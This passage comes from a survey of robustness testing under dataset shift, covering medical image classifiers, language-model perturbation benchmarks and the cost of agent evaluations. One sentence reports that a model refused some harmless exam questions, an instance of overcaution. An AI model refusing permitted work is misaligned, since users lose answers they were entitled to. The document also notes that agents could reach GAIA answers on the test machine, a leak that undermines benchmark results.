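| Mammogram, scanner | 27 | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

A new scanner can improve performance as well as reduce it, so the direction of the change matters. Classifiers trained on IDC images got worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images improved on IDC images. The counterfactual test reproduced both changes, but the ordinary perturbations did not reproduce the improvement.

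A test's predictions can correlate perfectly with the real changes and still be only half as large, so the team also reported the average gap between predicted and real changes. The gaps here are in points on a 100-point scale.

| New scanner or patients | Counterfactual images | Closest ordinary perturbation | Least accurate ordinary perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 1.7 | 4.1 (sharpness) | 4.5 (brightness, blur) |
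| IDC | 3.2 | 3.1 (blur) | 8.6 (brightness) |
| Men | 1.3 | 1.8 (brightness) | 2.7 (blur) |
| Women | 1.1 | 1.7 (gamma) | 3.7 (brightness) |
| Senograph 2000D (mammograms) | 3.1 | 3.3 (gamma) | 4.0 (contrast) |
| Lorad Selenia (mammograms) | 0.7 | 0.4 (contrast, sharpness, blur) | 0.6 (gamma) |
| Clearview CSm (mammograms) | 0.3 | 1.3 (gamma) | 1.9 (contrast) |

Blur did as well as the counterfactual images on IDC, and all five ordinary perturbations did better than the counterfactual images on Lorad Selenia. These perturbations barely changed the mammography scores, so they were probably accurate on Lorad Selenia because the real change there was small.

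The "closest" column also makes the ordinary perturbations look more useful than they are, because it selects the most accurate one after the results are known. Brightness was the most accurate of the five for men and the least accurate for women, so a tester without real images could not have known which perturbation to trust.

The results for recorded sex are less consistent than the correlation of 0.85 suggests. The real changes in performance were small and varied between classifiers, and no method estimated them reliably when the new patients were women. On mammograms, the counterfactual test underestimated the drop in performance, especially for the Senograph 2000D. This may be because about 90% of EMBED's images come from a single scanner, which leaves the generator few examples from the others.

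### Choosing between classifiers

A developer may also want to know which of several classifiers will do best on a new scanner. Stammel and colleagues measured this with the Kendall rank correlation τ, which compares the order of each pair of results. For chest X-ray scanners, τ was 0.49, much lower than the correlation of 0.93.

The 18 results form 153 pairs, and 81 of these compare a classifier moved to Philips with one moved to IDC. If every classifier moved to Philips got worse and every one moved to IDC improved, a test that predicted only the direction of these changes would order those 81 pairs correctly. With random guesses for the other 72, its τ would still be about 81/153, or 0.53. The reported τ of 0.49 is therefore no evidence that the test can identify the best of nine classifiers trained on the same scanner.

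The evidence is better for recorded sex, where τ was 0.70. Even if the test ordered all 81 pairs between the two groups correctly, τ within the groups would have to average at least 0.36 to give that result. The results are not independent, because they share architectures and test images, and the team reports no significance tests for any of these correlations.

### Why severity has no natural setting

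The mammography experiment shows why a fixed severity cannot work for every shift. Blurring the original test set gives each classifier the same predicted drop for every new scanner, but the real drops differed between scanners. Stronger blur might have matched the drop on the Senograph 2000D, but it would have exaggerated the drop on the Lorad Selenia. Choosing the right severity requires measuring the real shift, which takes the labelled images that the test was supposed to replace.

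Some benchmarks define severity by how much an image changes. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, use the similarity score SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. For each of 40 perturbations, their software searches for settings that bring SSIM to 0.90–0.98 at level 1 and down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Some perturbations never reach level 5, however strong the setting. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* also uses SSIM, but its target for level 5 is 0.30–0.40, so the same level represents a larger change in SSIM than in *MedFM-Robust*. A slight blur can also erase a hairline fracture while hardly affecting the whole image's SSIM.

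The severity of a shift can change which model looks best. *CNS-Bench* uses a generator to add snow, fog or a painted style to photographs in gradual steps. On the painted style, one vision transformer beat the other models at low severity but lost to them at high severity. In a separate experiment with simulated weather, a ResNet-50 stayed about 95% accurate up to a severity of 1.5 and began to fail at 2.0. A test that stopped at 1.5 would have made the model look robust, but its accuracy on real photographs of bad weather was lower than at any simulated severity up to 3.0. *CNS-Bench* suggests that the real photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as image quality.

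A model can also look safe because its training covered the perturbation, as with web-trained models and blurred photographs. Stammel and colleagues, for example, trained their classifiers on some blurred and recoloured images. The ordinary perturbations in their tests were stronger than the alterations usually used in training, but still caused almost no loss on mammograms, while real scanners caused substantial drops.

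The choice of measure can hide a problem too. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) applied the same five kinds of perturbation at six severities to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. AUC mostly held steady, but at a fixed threshold the share of sick patients caught and the share of false alarms both shifted. Islam and colleagues also favour tests tailored to the application, but simple perturbations remain in use. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), for example, tests chest X-ray models with noise, brightness and contrast, each at four severities.

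### What the generator costs and assumes

Simulating scanners takes little computation. Roschewitz and colleagues needed 20 GB of graphics memory to train their generator, which then produced over a million mammograms in less than seven hours on one graphics card. At that rate, simulating the 6,179 images in the Philips cohort would take under three minutes. The three real mammography cohorts needed 4,608 labels, but the simulated images need no new ones.

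Collecting data for the generator is harder. Stammel and colleagues trained a separate generator for each dataset, using images with a record of which scanner took them. Some of these images had to come from the target scanner. A hospital therefore cannot simulate a newly released scanner until somebody has collected images from it, although those images don't need diagnoses.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) reduce this burden by adapting an existing generator to each new dataset. Using about 5,000 images, 5% of the new dataset's training set, their adapted generator changed the direction an X-ray appeared to be taken from in 99.3% of cases. A generator trained from scratch on the same images did so in 68.4%.

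The method also needs a correct causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner and recorded sex both affect the image but not each other. Pneumonia is not in the graph, although it was three times as common on one scanner as on the other. If a hospital sends its sicker patients to one scanner, the generator could learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's look and add them to images of healthy lungs, which would still be labeled "healthy". The close match with real chest X-rays suggests that this did little damage here, but a tester without a real cohort couldn't check. Stammel and colleagues similarly warn that editing recorded sex may also change other features that happen to differ between male and female patients in the dataset.

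They leave review by radiologists to future work. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) gives some idea of what such a review might find, although it used a different generator. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds often received middling marks for realism, and the edited ones did slightly worse. Even a perfect mark would only mean that the images convince a radiologist, and a classifier may respond to details that people overlook.

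### Editing with prompts and masks

Other tests change the disease or medical device shown in an image instead of simulating a different scanner. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a text-guided image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays. The tester writes a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and marks two areas of the image. The generator follows the prompt inside the "edit" mask, restores the original image inside the "keep" mask, and may adjust the rest to avoid a visible border.

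The second mask is needed because generators learn misleading patterns too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so the two often appear together in training images. An earlier editing method that used only a prompt removed the drain along with the disease. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports the same problem with a different generator, which removed a pacemaker when the prompt asked for a heart of normal size.

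Pérez-García and colleagues used their edits to test two classifiers with known weaknesses. The first had been trained to detect COVID-19 using positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another, so it could score well by recognising the collection. It was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images. When the team removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive images, accuracy on these fell to 5.5% because the classifier still labelled nearly all of them positive. The second classifier detected pneumothorax with 93.3% accuracy, but was only 17.9% accurate on images where the team had removed the disease and kept the drain. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, while editing produced 628.

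Bad edits could also cause such drops, so the team ran the same tests on classifiers with less biased training. The COVID-19 classifier in this group scored 74.4% before editing and 76.0% after, while the pneumothorax classifier fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. These results are good evidence that the edits alone don't explain the first two classifiers' large drops. They are weaker evidence than a comparison with matched real images, because they can't show whether real images would cause drops of the same size. The masks also add work, since somebody has to outline the disease and the drain.

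Xing and colleagues used their generator, which needs no masks, to measure how far classifiers relied on a shortcut. Radiographers often X-ray very ill patients lying down, which changes the view, so a classifier may use the view as a clue to fluid around the lungs. The team trained ten classifiers, each on data with a stronger link between view and disease than the last. Changing only the view reversed 11% of predictions for the classifier trained with no added link and 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten and did not reveal the problem.

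With general-purpose image editors, researchers don't need to train a generator. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, used Google's Nano Banana to erase labels and side markers from 200 chest X-rays. The tested classifier's AUC barely changed, from 0.965 to 0.967, which suggests that the classifier didn't depend on these markings. Adding a small, calcified spot to the healthy lungs lowered AUC to 0.957.

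These editors also have the severity problem, because the tester sets the strength of an edit in words. Peng and colleagues added a streaky background pattern to photographs of the retina. A "mild" pattern had little effect for most diseases, but a "moderate" one cut a model's average confidence in the correct diagnosis from 0.996 to 0.822 for one eye disease. An expert rated the pattern edits 4.56 out of 5 for plausibility, which supports the realism of the images but doesn't measure how often a clinic's own patients will have eyes that look "moderate".

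## Language models: reworded questions and unknown training data

Stammel and colleagues knew which scanners were new to each classifier because they could list the scanners in their training data. Testers of language models rarely have this information. These models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the companies that build them generally don't publish the collections. A tester who can't inspect the training data often can't tell whether a test involves any dataset shift.

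A model that answers 900 of 1,000 public exam questions correctly may have memorised some of the answers if the exam and its answer key were in its training data. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), a study of small language models under noisy input, lists this overlap between training and test data among three problems that evaluations tend to overlook. Altering the questions, for example by misspelling words, doesn't guarantee that they are new to the model, because web text is full of misspellings, just as web image collections contain blurred photographs.

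Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but more often they test a requirement they can check without knowing the training data. A model that answers a question correctly should still do so when the wording changes but the right answer doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of test a contrastive evaluation. A model that can name the capital of France, but not when "capital" contains a typo, fails the requirement whatever its training data were. The cause of the failure may remain unclear, though. If the model had memorised the original question, its score on that question was too high, and some of the drop may have little to do with typos.

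### Fifteen ways to alter a question

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, released in March 2026 and revised in October) applies 15 perturbations to existing benchmarks. It tests two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks on general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The table shows how many points of accuracy four of the models lost, averaged across the benchmarks, under the most harmful perturbation of each type.

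| Type of perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level: typos, missing short words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
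| *Accuracy on the original questions (%)* | *78.6* | *74.0* | *81.5* | *43.5* |

Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 43.5% to 21.9%. This 21.6-point loss was the largest and seems to be the source of the paper's headline figure of about 21%. Padding the prompt barely changed the commercial models' scores, but word-level changes lowered their scores about as much as those of the open-weight models. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average loss across three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

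The word-level figures warrant some caution because that category contains six perturbations and the others three each, so it has more chances to include a very harmful one. The typos are also more frequent than most people make. By default, the software alters each word with a probability of 50%, which matches the highest of the three levels that Kodavali and Singh use (10%, 30% and 50% of words).

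A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This counts any change, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. For prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was between 0.8 and 0.91 for most perturbations, but only 0.63 for added line breaks. Adding line breaks to the test prompts could therefore change which model a buyer chooses.

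Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the perturbation. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term is the variation between questions, some of which are harder than others. The second is the variation between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

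In a test of ten questions with five versions each, model A might get eight questions right in every version and two wrong in every version, while model B might get every question right in four versions out of five. Both are 80% accurate with a total variance of 0.16, but A's brittleness is 0 and B's is 1. Most of the open-weight models scored around 0.5, and the commercial ones above 0.25. Harsher perturbations raise these scores. The team also ran each version only once, so any random variation between runs counts as brittleness.

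Testing eight models on six benchmarks, each in its original form and 15 perturbed versions, takes 768 runs. The whole study by Romanou and colleagues took more than 1,800 and still left out most combinations of perturbations, although a real prompt can have several flaws at once. Because the order of perturbations can affect the result, 15 perturbations make 210 ordered pairs and 2,730 ordered triples. When the researchers tested pairs on one model, Qwen3-8B, some lowered its accuracy by about 45%, far more than single perturbations did. They warn that the cost of running the models could "explode" as testers add perturbations, benchmarks and models.

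### Succeeding on all s variants

An average over variants can look good even if a model fails one version of nearly every problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, introduced a stricter score for models that write computer code:

1. Apply a random alteration to a programming problem s times, which gives s variants.
2. Have the model write a program for each variant.
3. Run each program on the problem's unit tests, which check whether it produces the right outputs.
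4. Count the problem as solved only if all s programs pass.

With one program per variant, the score is simply the share of problems solved in this sense. If the model writes n programs per variant, the score becomes

RP_s@k = E[1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and r is the number of the n rounds in which the programs for all s variants passed. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen rounds was fully successful.

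A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each variant would pass all five variants of a problem 59% of the time and all ten 35% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on the same problems, so scores fall more slowly as variants are added. Wang and colleagues tried every s, the number of variants per problem, from 1 to 10 on one model, CodeGen-16B, and found that the drop in score began to level off. They recommended s = 5 as a compromise, since the computation required grows in proportion to s.

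*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) and *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also adopt five variants of each problem. The latter adds a more lenient score that requires success on only some of the five. It uses five variants instead of five attempts at one prompt because repeated attempts would mainly measure the randomness in the model's output.

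The main *ReCode* results use a stricter standard than "worst of five". Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model succeeded on every variant, and there were up to 50 of these across ten kinds of alteration to the problem's description. CodeGen-16B solved 30.5% of the original problems in one benchmark and 12.8% by this standard. Current models write far better code, but their worst-of-5 and worst-of-50 scores still wouldn't be comparable.

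### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for current models, using questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The Google team has published only 112 of the questions, to make it harder for developers to train on the rest.

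The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, for a total of 58,752 attempts, which is 24 times as many as asking only the original questions once. Their main score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If a model got a question right in c of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). The family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 5/15, or a third.

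The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the family score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. A model that made independent errors 3% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The five models did much better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

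Models that score similarly on a single try can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points on the family score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Current models also have more trouble with pictures than with text. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. More reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

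These figures aren't error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ImageNet-A. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were selected. The family score also doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because a variant can change both a question's objects and its answer, and the top models did about as well on the variants as on the originals.

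The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models, either. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly in one attempt, below the best models' single-try scores. They didn't answer the variants or repeat any questions, so they have no family score to compare with the models'.

### Unlimited variants within a stated family

No amount of this testing can show that a model will cope with every possible shift. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) call that task "intractable" in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the plan for a competition on mathematical language models. They state this in passing and offer no proof, but an example shows why it should be true. If each word in a 50-word question can either stay as it is or contain one of five typos, the question has 6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁸, possible versions. A tester can run only a tiny fraction of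 them, and a model that answered all of those correctly could still fail on another. Typos are also only one kind of change, and nobody can list every way in which future users will write.

The competition therefore tests something narrower, which is whether a model that solves a problem also solves versions of it changed in stated ways. Mathematicians write symbolic templates to generate these versions. For one geometry problem, they replaced the three side lengths of a triangle with blanks, wrote down which lengths are allowed, and added a short program that calculates the answer. Every allowed set of lengths gives a new problem with a known answer, so the template can produce a practically unlimited number of problems without further labelling.

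Templates also make unknown training data less of a problem, because a model is unlikely to have trained on one particular random triangle. It may still have trained on the original problem and its solution method, so the organisers take half of their 180 problems from unpublished sources. Most of the effort goes into writing the templates, which takes experts' time.

If a model solves all of 300 variants drawn at random from a stated family, its failure rate across that family is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't extend to other families, and the model may still always fail on a rare variant within the family.

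The tester still has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Štefánik and colleagues label a model as not robust on a problem only if it fails on a majority of the variants, and they plan to leave out unclear cases. A model that fails on four of ten variants could therefore count as robust under their rule, whereas a single failure counts against it under Wang and colleagues' rule.

Entrants in the competition must predict these labels, for example from a model's internal activity. A reliable method could replace some of the testing. The organisers' first two attempts, on one model, were at best 58% and 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

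### Variants that change the question by accident

All of these tests depend on knowing the right answer to each variant, and a small edit can change that answer. One of the 15 perturbations in *Brittlebench* deletes short words, which could turn "raise the price to $5" into "raise the price $5", a different instruction. In *ReCode*, automatic synonym replacement changed "string", the programming term for a piece of text, to "chain".

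Romanou and colleagues checked for such accidents by having GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest perturbations. It marked only five, or 0.2%, as having lost necessary information. But human experts who checked a smaller sample agreed with it only 94% of the time. If GPT-5 rejected a similarly small share of that sample, nearly all the disagreements were over questions that it accepted and the experts rejected, which would put the experts' rejection rate close to 6%.

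If 6% of four-option questions became pure guesswork, a model with 79% accuracy would lose about 3 points. That would be enough to affect the results, since typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.3 points. Faulty questions can't explain everything, though, because runs of extra spaces remove nothing from a question and still lowered the same model's accuracy by 6.5 points.

Faulty variants distort worst-case scores more than average scores. Wang and colleagues had five annotators compare original and altered problems, and a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same in 90% of the pairs. If the other 10% were all faulty, they could lower an average score by at most ten points. But with five variants per problem, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the problems would have at least one faulty variant, and a model could fail all of these because of the faulty wording. The real effect is probably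 smaller, since a slight change in meaning often leaves the correct program the same.

Human review helps but removes a lot of material. In their final review, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families whose original questions people had found easy. The reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and variants that no longer tested the same skill. Selecting questions that models failed may have made such faults more common, because a good model will appear to fail a question with a wrong answer key.

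Calculating the answers doesn't eliminate errors either. The program that Štefánik and colleagues give for the triangle problem expresses a length as a fraction m/n and returns m + n, but it tries only denominators below 1,000. Sides of BC = 11, CA = 13 and AB = 5 satisfy the template's rules and give a length of 3509/1840. The program can't find this fraction, so it would mark a correct answer as wrong. A template can therefore generate any number of faulty variants unless somebody checks it across its whole range.

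Testers should include some variants that change the correct answer, because a model that ignored small details could do very well on harmless rewordings. In 8% of the wrong attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Štefánik and colleagues include problems that experts have made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a premise. On one of these, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. Deleting a premise would be a mistake in a test of rewording, but here the model is supposed to notice that the premise is missing.

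## AI agents: what each test run costs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task in many steps. A tester can reword an agent's instructions as easily as an exam question, but each new version needs at least one rollout, a complete attempt at the task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or roughly $1.84 each.

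The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. In one benchmark the agent fixes bugs in real software projects, and in another it handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The team used the standard version of each task and did not alter the instructions, websites or tools to see whether performance would drop. The $40,000 is therefore the price of held-out testing, and testing under dataset shift would cost extra.

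Testing one agent cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, on Online Mind2Web. They estimated that doing so would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else.

### Why an agent task costs more than a question

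A model answers an exam question in one call, but an agent calls the model again after every step, and each call normally includes the history of the task so far. Providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), so the tester pays for the early steps repeatedly.

Suppose an agent makes 30 calls and its history grows by 2,000 tokens each time. The total input is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens.

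GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. At those prices, an agent task with 30 calls, 930,000 input tokens in total and 500 output tokens per call would cost $7.44 for input and $0.60 for output, or $8.04 in total. A single question with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs less than four cents, so the agent task is over 200 times as expensive.

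Providers charge less to reuse text they have recently stored, a practice called caching. With this model, storing a million tokens for 30 minutes costs $10, and each reuse costs $0.40. Caching would reduce the price of the example to about $1.55, which is still 43 times the price of the question. The rollouts in Kapoor and colleagues' study used about 115,000 tokens on average. Some agents get stuck in loops, so a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one.

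Agents are also slow. One benchmark can take weeks if an agent attempts the tasks one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by running tasks on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once. If each rollout took ten minutes, 21,730 rollouts would take 151 days on one machine and about 12 hours on 300. The cost would be about the same, because the agents would use the same number of tokens and the machines would run for the same total hours.

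### A budget for shift testing

Dividing $40,000 by nine gives an average of about $4,400 per model. With ten test conditions and five repeats of each, the cost per model would be

($40,000 / 9) × 10 × 5 ≈ $222,000.

The table shows hypothetical costs for different test designs. They come from the earlier cost formula, with repeats but no retrainings, because outside testers can't retrain a commercial model.

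| Design | Passes through all nine benchmarks | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, once | 1 | $4,400 |
| 4 conditions, 5 repeats | 20 | $89,000 |
| 10 conditions, 5 repeats | 50 | $222,000 |
| 10 conditions, 8 repeats | 80 | $356,000 |
| 20 shifts at 5 severities, 5 repeats | 500 | $2.2 million |

Researchers already use designs like the second. *TraceBench* (2026), which tests agents that look for the causes of events in time series, has four main conditions and five repeats.

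The cost depends even more on the choice of benchmark than on the number of conditions. At the average prices above, 50 passes would cost $650 on ScienceAgentBench and $22,500 on Online Mind2Web. Fifty passes of the run that Kapoor and colleagues skipped would cost $1 million.

The illustration also assumes that a shifted task costs the same as the original. If a shift increased the 30-call example to 45 calls, the price without caching would rise from $8.04 to $17.46, because the later calls are the longest. A tester who budgeted from ordinary rollouts could then have less than half the money needed.

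Repeats can be expensive even without shift. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, calculates that eight repeats would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to $320,000. But running each task only once can miss most of an agent's unreliability. In the article's example from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row.

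### Princeton's reliability tests

Part of the leaderboard team has since run actual stress tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The procedure for each model was:

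1. Run every task five times without changes.
2. Run five paraphrases of every task, written by GPT-4o in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
3. Run the tasks with simulated faults, such as timeouts and server errors, in 20% of tool calls.
4. Run the tasks with changed data formats, for example "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number" and 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.
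5. Ask the agent how confident it is in each result, and have another language model check its actions for rule violations.

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Robustness to a change is

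R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1).

The table gives the GAIA results for four of the 15 agents, from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to faults | Robustness to new formats | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
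| 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Rewording cut the second agent's accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%, although this agent had the highest overall reliability score on GAIA. The weakest agent was as consistent as the best, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time.

Most agents scored close to 1 on faults and new formats, but the fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent in about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one-in-three chance of receiving any error.

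Some paraphrases may also be easier than the originals. One sample task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out many realistic shifts, such as a reorganised database or a new version of an online service.

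They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. That score averages consistency, robustness and how well the agent's confidence predicts success. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because many robustness scores were near their maximum. Accuracy still varies more than reliability when both are measured by distance from a perfect score, but the difference is much smaller. The best agent on each scale has 76% less error than the worst in accuracy and 58% less in reliability.

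If steps 3 and 4 took one run each, the procedure needed 12 rollouts per task, or 2,292 per model. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, that comes to about $4,200 per model and $63,000 for all 15. The time limits were ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for an airline task, so testing one model could take up to 356 hours on a single machine. These runs cover only three kinds of shift, at one severity each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also testing how well agents recover from failures and how well people can govern them, which would take more runs.

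### The software around the model

The prompts, tools and control program that turn a model into an agent are called its scaffold. The scaffold determines how often the model is called and how much text each call includes, so it can change the cost of a test severalfold. The Hugging Face article describes a $22,000 study called Exgentic, in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

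Higher spending doesn't reliably buy better results. Single GAIA runs on the leaderboard cost between $7.80 and $2,829. The most expensive used OpenAI's o3 model and got 28.5% of the answers right. With the same general-purpose scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard. The accuracy figures need some caution because the team later found that agents using this scaffold could access the GAIA answers, either in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting copies.

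The effects of scaffold and model are often hard to separate. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, but the cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4, so the model may account for part of it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, with the same model, GPT-5.4. They reached the same accuracy on one benchmark, but Codex was cheaper and faster. The paper also reports that switching to Claude Code on a scientific programming benchmark raised accuracy for one Claude model and lowered it for another. A stress-test result for an agent therefore applies to a particular combination of model and scaffold, and a protocol has to specify both.

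### Tests that require training

For some scientific models, the main expense is computer time instead of tokens. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets from fields such as fluid dynamics and astrophysics. To evaluate one model design, a researcher trains it on each dataset with five different learning rates, for 12 hours each time on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. That takes

16 × 5 × 12 = 960 H100-hours,

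or about $2,400 at the coalition's assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Comparing four designs takes 3,840 hours and about $9,600. The evaluation of one design involves 80 training runs, so adding five random seeds would mean 400 runs and about $12,000. Parallel processors would again shorten the wait without reducing the number of processor-hours.

PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, involves both kinds of expense. The coalition estimates that one evaluation costs about $9,500, including about $8,000 for model calls and $1,320 for another model to grade the results.

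### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Prices are falling for a given level of performance and rising for the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the first trend by fitting

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂ t,

where price is the cost of running a benchmark, score is the model's result and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price for models with the same score. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and benchmarks in science, mathematics and software repair, they found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

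If the first trend continued, stress tests that cost $222,000 this year would cost $22,000 to $44,000 next year for a model of the same quality. Testing next year's best model could cost more than $222,000. The estimates for software repair are less certain because they are based on only 21 data points, and none of the estimates cover the models of late 2026.

The next table shows what the 30-call example costs at list prices, without caching. The 2025 prices come from Kapoor and colleagues, the August 2026 prices from *TraceBench*, and the last two from OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* and TrustList.

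| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 30-call task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | $15 | $75 | $15.08 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | August 2026 | $5 | $30 | $5.10 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | August 2026 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $10.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $8.04 |

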